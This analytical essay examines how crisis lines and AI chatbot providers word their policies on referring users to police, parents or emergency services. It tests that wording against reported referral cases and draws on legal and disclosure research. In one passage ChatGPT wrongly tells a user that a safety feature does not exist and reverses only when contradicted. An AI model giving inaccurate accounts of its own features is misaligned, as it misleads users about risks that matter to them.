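Samaritans gives the most detail about who may be contacted because it matches each service to a situation. The ambulance service may get the details of someone who needs help, the police may check on a caller in immediate danger from another person, and social services may arrange to speak to the caller. 988's guide uses the term "emergency service intervention" for any request to send a police officer, a firefighter or a medic, so a caller who hears that phrase cannot assume that only paramedics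 will arrive. The network's terms also mention that the caller may get a bill for the ambulance or the hospital stay, a possibility that notices usually leave out.

988's staff are supposed to seek the caller's agreement before dispatching help. The form supervisors use to review each case has one box for whether the counsellor tried to get consent and another for whether they had exhausted all other options. Callers will therefore often know that help is on its way, but the network does not commit to telling them in its public answer. The August 2026 statement gives callers a right to ask that their counsellor not share personal information, but it does not specify whether the counsellor can refuse in an emergency.

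The crisis lines are frank about what they can do without knowing who someone is. Samaritans says that callers decide what information to give, and that it can't contact those who withhold their details except by replying to an email. 988 warns that "confidential" and "anonymous" mean different things, since its technology may collect a caller's IP address and general location even if the caller never gives a name. Most chatbot users would need the same warning, particularly those with an account in their own name.

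988 and Samaritans also publish some figures. Fewer than 2% of 988 calls involve emergency services, and the caller consents in more than half of those cases, so fewer than 1% of calls lead to an involuntary dispatch. In one annual review, Samaritans reported 3,790 safeguarding concerns and 1,198 referrals to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or the police, or roughly one referral for every three concerns. Crisis Text Line says such sharing happens "in rare cases" but doesn't give a number.

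### OpenAI's changing test for the police

OpenAI has published two main versions of its test for police referrals. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026, it wrote that it notifies the police when a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The newer wording is firmer about the response because it drops "may". Its description of the danger is narrower in one way and broader in others. "Credible" suggests that reviewers should discount jokes and fantasies. But "risk" is broader than "threat", and the new wording omits "serious physical", so on a literal reading the test now covers a planned slap or even the theft of someone's savings. OpenAI surely doesn't intend to call the police in every such case, but a user who compares the two posts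 can't tell whether the company changed its policy or only its phrasing.

The company also changed its description of which conversations reach reviewers. In 2025, it referred to users "who are planning to harm others". In 2026, it referred to detecting when someone attempts to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence". The word "potentially" makes the description broader and probably more accurate, since software can't determine who has a real plan.

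OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, means and time. That is a good reason not to require all three, but users learn only what isn't required. The message about Mark Ellis includes a target and a means but no time for an attack, and users can't tell from the post whether that is enough. OpenAI could keep its flexibility and still give an example of a case it would refer and one it wouldn't.

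OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is the most obvious place for a user to look for the consequences, but it doesn't mention law enforcement, parents or self-harm. The page, which OpenAI updated less than a week after the April post, lists measures such as warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing content. OpenAI may see a referral as separate from enforcing its rules, which would explain the omission. A user who doesn't know about that distinction could reasonably conclude that losing the account is the worst that can happen.

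In October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures that fall well short of a referral. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company plans new ways to intervene when a conversation shows signs that someone is "fixating on violence" or on the idea of seriously harming another person. ChatGPT will be able to end such conversations. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that the company may temporarily suspend users who keep having them. Users will have to interpret the new term "fixating", which might describe a man who complains about his boss every evening for a month, even though he is nowhere near the threshold for referral to the police.

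### Suicidal users and the police

In the August 2025 post, OpenAI also said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", its clearest statement of something it doesn't do. For the man with a suicide plan for tonight, this is the most useful sentence from the company, but because it says "currently", he can't tell how long it will remain true.

The April 2026 post neither repeats nor withdraws the sentence. It mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes pointing them to local crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or relatives and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. The alerts to parents and to an adult's chosen contact are the only steps outside the chat that OpenAI has described for these users. The 2025 position therefore probably still holds, but users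 have to infer that from what the April post leaves out, and OpenAI could change its practice without contradicting that post.

Even if OpenAI keeps to its position of not referring self-harm cases to the police, they may still learn about a suicidal user. If worried relatives call the police and officers then ask OpenAI for the user's data, its January 2026 policy allows the company to disclose it in an emergency. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data to a government, but it can withhold notice in an emergency if telling them could cause danger.

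The separation between self-harm and harm to others also fails in some of the worst cases, such as when a father writes that he is going to die and take his children with him. OpenAI presumably applies its test for harm to others in such a case, but its posts don't say so, and someone who reads only the 2025 sentence might think the self-harm policy applies.

Users may also mistake an ordinary support message for a sign that someone has reported them. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice such as "Help is available" when it detects possible distress. The trigger can be something the user typed or, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, a page on the screen. On its help pages, OpenAI calls this a "gentle check-in" meant to make support easier to reach. It also says that it doesn't monitor conversations with the crisis lines and that their staff can't see the user's account.

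### What parents hear

Parents can receive an alert on much weaker evidence than the police. OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message, push notification or all three. In April 2026 it wrote that parents "may be notified" of "possible signs of acute distress", but it doesn't define that phrase. It surely covers a teenager who has a suicide plan, but one who is panicking about an exam or skipping meals can't tell whether it covers them.

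The alerts now also cover violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* describes notifications to parents when a linked account breaks ChatGPT's rules on violent threats or acts. Income Magazine reports that, under the October 2026 plans, OpenAI will also tell parents if it suspends their child's account for repeated conversations about violence. A boy who writes every day about wanting to hurt a classmate might therefore lose his account, and his parents might find out, even if he never poses an "imminent and credible" risk. A notice for teenagers that mentioned only distress would omit the alerts and suspensions for violence.

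The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Income Magazine (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

The phrase "may be notified" is accurate even if no alert comes, so it gives parents and teenagers little guidance. Parents may assume they will hear about a crisis and watch less closely, while teenagers may fear that any sad remark will be reported to their parents. The notice would be more useful to both if it gave the usual delay before an alert and stated that the system misses some cases.

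### A separate request for consent

Dedicated mental-health products can ask users about escalation more directly than general chatbots usually do. Menthra's *Crisis Intervention Authorisation* (April 2026) asks users for permission to contact a person they have nominated, an assigned clinician or emergency services. The nominated person gets "a safety alert only, never conversation content". Users are more likely to notice this separate request than a clause in a long privacy policy.

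Menthra's page describes the response specifically but the trigger vaguely. The trigger is that "our crisis detection identifies imminent risk of harm to yourself or others". A user can't check her own words against that, because it describes the software's output. She also gives a single permission that covers both harm to herself and harm to others. She may well want her sister to be told if she becomes suicidal, but not if the software mistakes a furious remark about her brother for a threat. Crisis Text Line gives a good example of the danger but describes what follows more loosely.

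### Asking the chatbot itself

Many users will never open these pages and will instead ask the chatbot, which may give a wrong answer. In September, NPR (2026) reported that a producer who was new to ChatGPT had asked it about Trusted Contact, the alert scheme for adults. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't seeing such a feature for that scenario and suggested that she might be thinking of another app. When a reporter insisted that the feature was OpenAI's, ChatGPT agreed that it existed and correctly explained that users have to set it up in advance.

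The producer had been talking to the chatbot aloud, and an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, which may explain part of the first answer. This is also only one conversation. But ChatGPT changed its answer only because someone who already knew the truth contradicted it. A user who asks whether the police might read her messages usually doesn't know the truth, and if she believed the first reply, she would stop there.

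Aaronson and Moreno (2026) questioned chatbots more systematically in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* They studied OpenAI, Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. For each company, they compared its website and technical documents with the answers that older and newer versions of its chatbot gave to the same five questions. One question was what protocol the chatbot follows when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. Another was whether it shares conversations with third parties, and in what circumstances.

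They found that Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek addressed self-harm on their websites and that xAI did not. None of the four named anyone accountable for responsible AI. Addressing self-harm is a low bar for a trigger statement, because a company can discuss it at length without telling users when it would contact someone. The technical documents also offered little about protecting individual users.

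The chatbots' answers could change between versions. When asked about responsibility to users, Gemini 2.5 gave an answer that attributed it to AI systems themselves, while Gemini 3's answer attributed it to developers and organisations. Aaronson and Moreno warn that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about their own systems. They treat the answers as evidence of how a company trained its model rather than of what the company does.

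The answer also depends on how the user words the question. A chatbot asked what protocol *it* follows can truthfully reply that it offers sympathy and a crisis line number, leaving out the software that flags the conversation and the staff who may read it, because neither is part of the chatbot. A user would do better to ask whether anyone at the company can read the conversation and whom they might tell, and then to check the answer against the company's own pages.

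A wrong answer could also expose the provider to a legal claim. Aaronson and Moreno mention a British Columbia case in which Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's misinformation. A user whose chatbot assured him that nothing he wrote would leave the conversation might try a similar argument after a referral. A court could well treat a report about a dangerous person differently from a customer-service error, but the company would still have to explain why its chatbot contradicted its published policy.

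### The wordings compared

The table gives the main tests in short form. It leaves out court orders and the general clauses about protecting the organisation.

| Provider and date | Danger to the user | Danger to others, and abuse | Who may hear | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline, 2024 to August 2026 | Imminent risk with no less invasive plan agreed, or an attempt in progress | Imminent risk of harm; abuse of a minor or elder; threats to centres | 911, police or sheriff | "Must" for staff; "sole discretion" in the terms |
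| Crisis Text Line, July 2025 | Example: intent, desire and ability, a plan to act soon, and no safe de-escalation | Death or serious injury; abuse that the law requires it to report | Emergency services; local authorities | "May" |
| Samaritans, undated page and November 2025 | Caller unable to make decisions; all children | Child or vulnerable adult at risk; suspected crime; threats to volunteers or staff | Ambulance, police or social services | "May" and "might" |
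| Trans Lifeline, undated | Only if the caller asks | Credible threat to a third party; child abuse laws | "Authorities" | "Will only" |
| OpenAI, adults, August 2025 and April 2026 | No police referral as of August 2025; chosen contact if the user has set one up | Imminent and credible risk of harm | Police; chosen contact for self-harm | "Notify" for the police, under flexible criteria |
| OpenAI, linked teenage accounts, April to October 2026 | Possible signs of acute distress | Breaking the rules on violence; suspension for repeated talk of violence | Parents | "May" for distress |
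| Menthra, April 2026 | Imminent risk, as its software detects it | The same test | Nominated contact, clinician or emergency services | "May", with the user's permission |

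## Could users have predicted the outcome? Fair warning and informed choice

Since June 2025, staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have had to decide whether to report several users to the police, and journalists have made some of those decisions public. We can use these cases to test the companies' published wording. A careful reader who knew only that wording and the user's messages should be able to predict whether the company would report the user. The known cases are a skewed sample, because cases that a reviewer dismissed rarely reach the news.

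### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. Some employees took the messages as a sign of real danger and wanted to alert the police, according to the Indian outlet Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones reports that the victims were two relatives at home, and five children and an educator at a secondary school.

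O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister that month. According to the letter, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it were discovered today. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

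OpenAI published the first of its two main referral tests in August 2025, so a reader that June could not have consulted either. The August test required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". If the messages gave no target or date, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, a careful reader would probably have expected no referral under that test. The April 2026 test still requires an "imminent" risk, so the same reader would probably expect no referral under it either, but OpenAI says it would now make one.

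The old and new thresholds both use the words "imminent" and "credible", so most of the change lies in how OpenAI applies them. The main public sign of this change is the remark that a user need not mention a target, means and timing. It is hard to know how differently reviewers would have acted, since OpenAI made its statement after the attack was widely known.

OpenAI's own staff disagreed about when to refer users to the authorities. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees from several departments went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company was also concerned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

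In one of the ten cases, OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play an attack on his school for hours at a time. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. The employees knew of no violence by him since.

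The Texas messages included a target and a means, so the outcome depended on whether the rule covers role-play. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI acknowledges that people write about violence in fiction, but doesn't explain when a story about real classmates stops being fiction. The employees at the meeting disagreed even though they could read the conversations and knew the company's reasoning, so users who had only the published sentence could hardly have predicted the outcome any better.

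### Threats typed to Claude

Anthropic has published at least three thresholds for giving user data to the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* compares two. The privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026 allows disclosure to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", while a report on government requests refers to "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". The third, in the company's policy on such requests, covers an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026).

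Only the first threshold includes property, and only the third requires the harm to be imminent. The second and third also concern requests from the authorities, whereas Anthropic acted without a request in the cases below. The privacy policy, the vaguest of the three, therefore fits those cases best.

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers reported them. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she later said she uses AI like a diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish report, adds that she denied any intention to attack. Court records list a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The charge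 is unproven.

A careful reader of the privacy policy would have known that Anthropic could report a message like this, since it named a target, and a weapon followed a day later. The word "may" in the policy leaves open whether Anthropic would report it. Someone who thinks of a chat as a diary was probably more surprised that anyone had read the message.

Human review could matter to the charge. Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida statute covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". If a court decided a reviewer is such a person, the company's practice of human review would help make the message a crime. Users would have a strong interest in knowing about that practice before they wrote anything.

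A San Francisco man told Claude in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned him and told the police four days later. He told a local newspaper that he hadn't been serious, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

Most readers would have expected a report here too, because the message combined a weapon with an identifiable person. But they could not have predicted how Anthropic would handle it. A four-day wait is hard to reconcile with an imminent danger, although staff may have needed the time to find or investigate the message. According to Boguslaw in *The American Prospect*, Anthropic also refused to show the police what the man had written, citing internal policy, so the officers had to assess the threat without reading it.

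Anthropic shared more in a South Korean case. On 24 November, a man in his 40s who was annoyed by Claude's answers told it that he would blow up the company's headquarters and ship the explosives as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. On 2 December they searched his home with a tactical unit on standby, found no explosives and concluded that he posed no danger. He said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that the police closed the case, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) says the police had not formally booked him and were still considering whether a message to a chatbot could lead to a charge.

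Taken literally, his message meets all three of Anthropic's thresholds, except perhaps for the word "imminent". But many people who swear at a chatbot would assume nobody takes them literally. None of the thresholds mentions jokes or angry exaggeration, so a user can't tell how much allowance the reviewers make for either.

### A father's messages in Brazil

The authorities held the Brazilian farmer for 54 days after OpenAI's report, and his messages would satisfy almost any published criterion. vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, a Kyrgyz report based on the BBC, says that he wrote of killing his son by 20 June and claimed to have tried to hire someone to kill both the boy and himself. Investigators also found that he had looked up poisons, including ricin. Officers who searched his house seized bottles of unidentified substances and a rope with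 a noose. A careful reader would have expected a referral under either of OpenAI's tests.

He had also written about ending his own life, so the referral shows that a suicidal user can still fall under the test for harm to others.

The consequences were much harder to foresee. The FBI forwarded OpenAI's report to Brazil, where a cybercrime laboratory in the Ministry of Justice passed it to the state police, an officer told Oliveira (2026). The man's lawyer says he was writing nonsense and took no practical steps. LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله*, a Lebanese report, states that he had not been formally charged at that point because Brazilian law doesn't usually punish preparation alone. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. He may therefore have spent nearly eight weeks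 in custody over messages that were not a crime.

A chatbot company can tell users that a report may reach the police in their own country through the FBI, even though it can't predict what a foreign court will do. It can also say whether it sends the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages, since a user who expects the context to clear him would want to know that beforehand.

Another OpenAI referral was harder to dispute. A Florida man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend was also calling and texting her repeatedly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

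### From 15 to 30 a year to more than 200 a quarter

Before it changed its criteria, OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would make more than 800 a year, at least 26 times as many as before.

The two figures don't explain why the number rose. OpenAI may have lowered its threshold, or its software may have become better at finding threats. ChatGPT may have more users, or more of them may write about violence. The earlier figure comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the later one from the company, so they may not measure the same thing. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, so nobody can calculate a rate.

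The totals also don't show how many of the reported users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as evidence. One is about the Brazilian farmer, whom no court has convicted.

Still, the figures show that practice can change a lot while the wording hardly changes. The differences between the August 2025 and April 2026 posts don't suggest an increase this large, whatever caused it.

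OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. If a conversation reaches the police without a court order, it is now probably because the company decided to send it, so users depend on the company's judgment.

### Fair notice

Criminal courts have long dealt with the problems of vague wording. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) involved a man who was convicted after joining about 200 demonstrators outside an Illinois high school. The city's ordinance banned any noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session.

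The Court described three harms of vague laws. They may trap innocent people who had no fair warning. They leave basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who make them case by case. And when a vague law affects speech, people avoid saying things it allows. OpenAI's meeting about ten cases looks much like the second harm, since employees were settling a policy on life and death by arguing over individual users.

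Yet the Court upheld the ordinance. "We can never expect mathematical certainty from our language," Justice Marshall wrote. Illinois courts had already interpreted similar words narrowly, and the ordinance applied only next to a school while it was in session. Anyone could also judge a disturbance by its effect on lessons. The Court contrasted the ordinance with one it had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the pavement for "annoying" passers-by.

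Flexible words can therefore give fair notice if something else fixes their meaning. Chatbot users have very little to clarify such words, because they can't look up how reviewers decided earlier cases. OpenAI's promised safety report could help, since Rijo says it will include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears. The examples would be most useful if they included cases the company decided not to refer.

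The legal philosopher Lon Fuller treated publicity as one of the conditions for having law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways. These include keeping his code secret and publishing a code but ignoring it when he decides cases. By Fuller's reasoning, a company gives users fair notice only if it publishes its criterion and its reviewers apply it.

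These ideas fit a private company badly in some ways. The constitutional rule against vague laws binds governments. A provider can close an account or pass on information, but it can't fine or imprison anyone, and the police and courts that act on its report must follow their own rules. Criminal courts also tend to resolve doubts in favour of the accused, whereas a provider must also consider the possible victim. A man who is planning to attack a school has no strong claim to know exactly how much he can write before someone reports him.

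The argument from fair notice is much stronger for people who have done nothing wrong. In criminal law, a person who wants to stay out of trouble can usually keep well within the rules. But the woman who wishes she hadn't woken up has broken no rule, and she could avoid an unwanted visit only if she knew what would trigger it.

Vague wording also frustrates people who want more referrals. Twenty-one US prosecutors wrote to AI companies in December 2026, asking them to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI's policies mention weapons only vaguely and that it has no policy requiring it to alert the police, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also asked companies to publish their firearm safety policies in one place.

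### What users would want to know before they type

Medical law offers a different test. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material.

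A chatbot user has to decide whether to type a particular sentence. Most people would probably consider it significant that a stranger might read it, a relative might get a message, or the police might come to the door. Even if few users are referred, the risk is material because the consequences can be so serious. The possibility of rescue may also be material, since some users will want to know that somebody would send an ambulance if they took an overdose.

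The test also limits what a provider has to disclose. Hardly anyone needs to know the detection signals to decide whether to confide in a chatbot, so informed consent is mainly a reason to publish criteria and consequences.

Consent has a smaller role when someone else is in danger. A patient can refuse an operation, but a man who has threatened his neighbour can't veto a call to the police. Therapists may likewise warn a potential victim even if the client objects, though their profession still expects them to explain this at the start. Users can choose what to reveal, and the provider can respect that choice without giving up its power to act.

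### The unequal effects of discretion

In another 1972 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, partly because it gave the police "almost unfettered discretion". When a rule leaves much undecided, the people who apply it fill the gaps with their own assumptions, which may work against some groups more than others.

Public evidence shows that chatbot reviewers are inconsistent, but not that they are biased. OpenAI's investigators and lawyers applied different thresholds for referral, and two teenagers who wrote about school shootings got different responses. The company's published total isn't broken down by race, age or language, so it is unknown whether some groups are referred more often. Reviewers are probably more likely to misread slang, translated messages or the words of someone in a psychotic episode than plain English, but nobody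 seems to have measured this for chatbots.

A mistaken referral can also do more damage to some people than to others. The Washington Post, which has counted fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed, and found that the police killed Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. The count covers every kind of police encounter, many of them with armed people, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a visit prompted by a chatbot would be. But it suggests that police contact is more dangerous for some users, even when everyone reads the same warning that "we may contact the police."

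Some referrals also involve a conflict of interest. In San Francisco and South Korea the threats were against Anthropic, so the company was both a possible victim and the judge of the evidence. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic's security staff track worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and he fears that such monitoring will extend to peaceful critics of AI. Anthropic may well apply the same threshold to threats against itself as to threats against a sheriff's office, but its three published thresholds don't show whether it does. Some crisis lines are more open about this, because they list threats to their own staff as a separate trigger.

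### When detail is worth its cost

Somebody has to turn a broad phrase into specific triggers. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed when that work is worth doing. In his account, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while officials decide what a standard requires only when they judge what someone has already done. A rule takes more work to create because its author has to work out the answers in advance, but a standard is harder to use because each person who wants to know where they stand, and each official who decides a case, must work out the answer again.

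Let D be the extra work of writing a rule, s the average work saved each time someone applies it, and n the number of times people apply it. The rule saves work overall when n × s is greater than D, so the number of cases matters a great deal.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a provider spends $50,000 deciding whether it will ever contact someone outside the service when a user expresses a wish to be dead but has no plan. If the answer saves a reviewer two minutes per case, worth about $1, the work pays for itself after 50,000 cases. A large chatbot probably receives that many such messages fairly quickly. This calculation leaves out the benefit to users, who no longer have to guess.

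How much work a rule saves also depends on how similar the cases are. Wishes to be dead, past self-harm and furious remarks about a boss probably come up constantly in much the same form, so a provider can cover each with a one-sentence rule. Violent plots are rarer and differ more. A rule written for a schoolboy's role-play would be of little use for a farmer's search for poisons. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours rules for everyday messages and leaves more room for a standard when reviewers are considering a police referral.

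Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also distinguishes how detailed a norm is from when its author supplies the detail. OpenAI already assesses serious cases using "structured criteria". If those criteria are detailed, the company has already done much of the work, and publishing them would take little extra effort. It would then need another reason to keep them private, such as the risk of evasion.

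The comparison with law is imperfect here too. Kaplow assumes that lawmakers want people to adjust their conduct to the rule, but a provider wants this only in some cases. It would want a user to stop planning an attack, but it would not want a suicidal user to stop mentioning his plans.

### Bad lists, broken promises and unread notices

A list of triggers can flag harmless people and miss dangerous ones. A list that required an explicit threat, an identifiable target and a stated means would have flagged the irritated man in South Korea and might well have missed the user in Tumbler Ridge. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* argues that planning a murder and writing a murder mystery are obviously different, but that nobody can write reasonable rules for every possible situation.

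However, neither company was applying a public list in those two cases. Anthropic reported the harmless man under broad wording, and OpenAI relied on its staff's judgment when it decided not to report the user in Tumbler Ridge. Much of the error occurs because violence is hard to predict from text, and different wording wouldn't change that. A provider can also add a clause for dangerous cases that its list doesn't cover, and users would still learn more from the list and clause together than from a phrase like "serious harm".

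A more serious worry is that a provider that uses precise wording promises more consistency than its reviewers can deliver. If Anthropic had told users that it reports threats to life within a day, that statement would have been false in the San Francisco case. People may disagree about how to apply even a well-defined criterion, as the survey of pediatricians on "reasonable suspicion" suggests. Before publishing a criterion, a provider could give several reviewers the same old cases and count how often they agree. If they often disagree, the provider would do better to publish a looser criterion and admit that reviewers could decide the hard cases either way.

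Many users will never read the notice. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A longer trigger statement could easily go unread too, which is a good reason to put the most important sentences where users will see them.

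The fact that few users read the details is a weaker reason for leaving them out altogether. Fuller answered the same objection to publishing laws. He argued that publication is worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred looks, because others follow those who know, and because people can't criticise a law they have never seen. For example, Anthropic's privacy policy and its report on government requests were both public, so Tom's Hardware could point out that they used different thresholds.

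## Whether more detailed notices change what people disclose

People who do read a trigger statement may disclose less. If a woman who wishes she hadn't woken up learns that staff may read her messages, she might keep the thought to herself, and then nobody can help her with it. A provider could reasonably fear that a more detailed notice will lead users to hide more.

A provider that sometimes contacts relatives or the police can't honestly leave out the limits of confidentiality, so it can only choose how much detail to give. It therefore needs to know whether people disclose less after a detailed explanation of the limits than after a vague one. Most of the research instead tests whether people disclose less when they're told that confidentiality has limits than when no limits are mentioned, and it mostly involves therapists, doctors and interviewers rather than chatbots.

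### Mentioning limits at all

Woods and McNamara (1980), in *Confidentiality*, randomly assigned 60 undergraduates to three groups and interviewed them with 20 questions already rated for intimacy. They promised one group confidentiality, warned another that its answers might not stay strictly confidential, and told the third nothing about it. Thwing (1984), who reviews the experiment in *The Effect of Differential Levels of Assumed Confidentiality on Amount of Self-Disclosure*, reports that the warned students answered in less depth than either of the other groups.

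Two similar experiments had weaker results. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure* (Kobocow, 1981) reports interviews with 90 seventh and eighth graders under the same three kinds of instruction. On the 17 most sensitive questions, children promised confidentiality revealed the most and those given a warning revealed the least, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Thwing describes a 1982 experiment that used open-ended questions and found the same non-significant trend.

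These volunteers risked little more than embarrassment if an interviewer repeated their answers. A warning of more serious consequences, such as an ambulance being sent to someone's home, could have a much larger effect on what people disclose. It could also have a smaller effect, because someone in a crisis has a stronger reason to talk than a student in an experiment.

Surveys that ask people to predict their own behaviour often seem to show a large effect. Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues (1984) review several in *Confidentiality*. In one, 42% of 108 people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who might have to reveal what they said in court. In another, 121 adult education students said they wouldn't think about confidentiality when deciding what to tell a therapist unless they were specifically warned that it might be absent. If warned, they said, they would disclose much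 less about sensitive subjects. Appelbaum and colleagues doubt that such answers carry over to real situations, because someone filling in a form in a classroom can easily say she would keep quiet when she doesn't need help.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports the largest of the experiments, in which 562 students at three Californian high schools listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised unconditional confidentiality in one version, promised it with conditions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would go back.

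Of the students who heard a promise of confidentiality, conditional or unconditional, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. The promises also raised the share who would seek care in future from 53% to 67%. But adding conditions lowered the share who would return to the doctor, from 72% with the unconditional promise to 62% with the conditional one.

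Even so, the doctor who promised confidentiality with conditions did at least as well as the one who never raised the subject (62% versus 53%). The gap could be chance, since each group had fewer than 200 students, but it suggests that stating the limits honestly doesn't have to put people off more than saying nothing does.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on undergraduates, where students who heard nothing about confidentiality were more open than those who heard a warning. The results may differ because people started with different assumptions. Most of the seventh and eighth graders in Kobocow's interviews assumed their answers were confidential unless the interviewer told them otherwise, so a warning meant less privacy than they had expected. Teenagers at a doctor's appointment may assume that the doctor will talk to their parents, so even a promise of confidentiality with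 exceptions could reassure them.

In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high-school students, 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Only about a third knew that they had a right to confidentiality for specific health issues. A teenager who reads that a chatbot may alert parents to "possible signs of acute distress" could also go without help, especially if she can't tell which signs count.

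### A short account or a full one

Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed?*, compared detailed and vague descriptions of the limits of confidentiality. They told some participants that therapy would be absolutely confidential, gave others a brief, general account of the limits, and gave the rest a detailed account. Participants promised absolute confidentiality reported the most willingness to disclose information, and there was no difference between the other two groups.

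If the same is true of chatbots, a vague notice already causes most of the loss in openness. Adding detail would reduce openness only a little more, and users would at least know what to expect. This finding is the best experimental support here for a detailed trigger statement, but participants only reported what they would do, and a survey with too few participants can miss a modest difference.

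An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a detailed notice led ten more people with passing thoughts of death to speak up, and ten people with a suicide plan for that night to keep quiet, the total number of disclosures would stay the same. A provider would probably welcome the first change and be alarmed by the second, so it would want to know about both.

Detail can also reveal a policy that people dislike. In *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose*, Kremer and Gesten (1998) gave clients and potential clients one of three descriptions: the standard limits of confidentiality, a rationale for accepting limited confidentiality, or the information that managed care typically requires. Under managed care, US health insurers oversee treatment and require therapists to send them information about it. People given the managed care description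 were less willing to disclose than those given the standard limits.

Everyone in this comparison knew that confidentiality had limits, so the difference probably reflects how much the therapist would pass on and how routinely. Chatbot users may react similarly to a sentence such as "Our staff may read any conversation the software picks out". If an accurate description puts users off, the provider's policy may be a problem as well as its wording.

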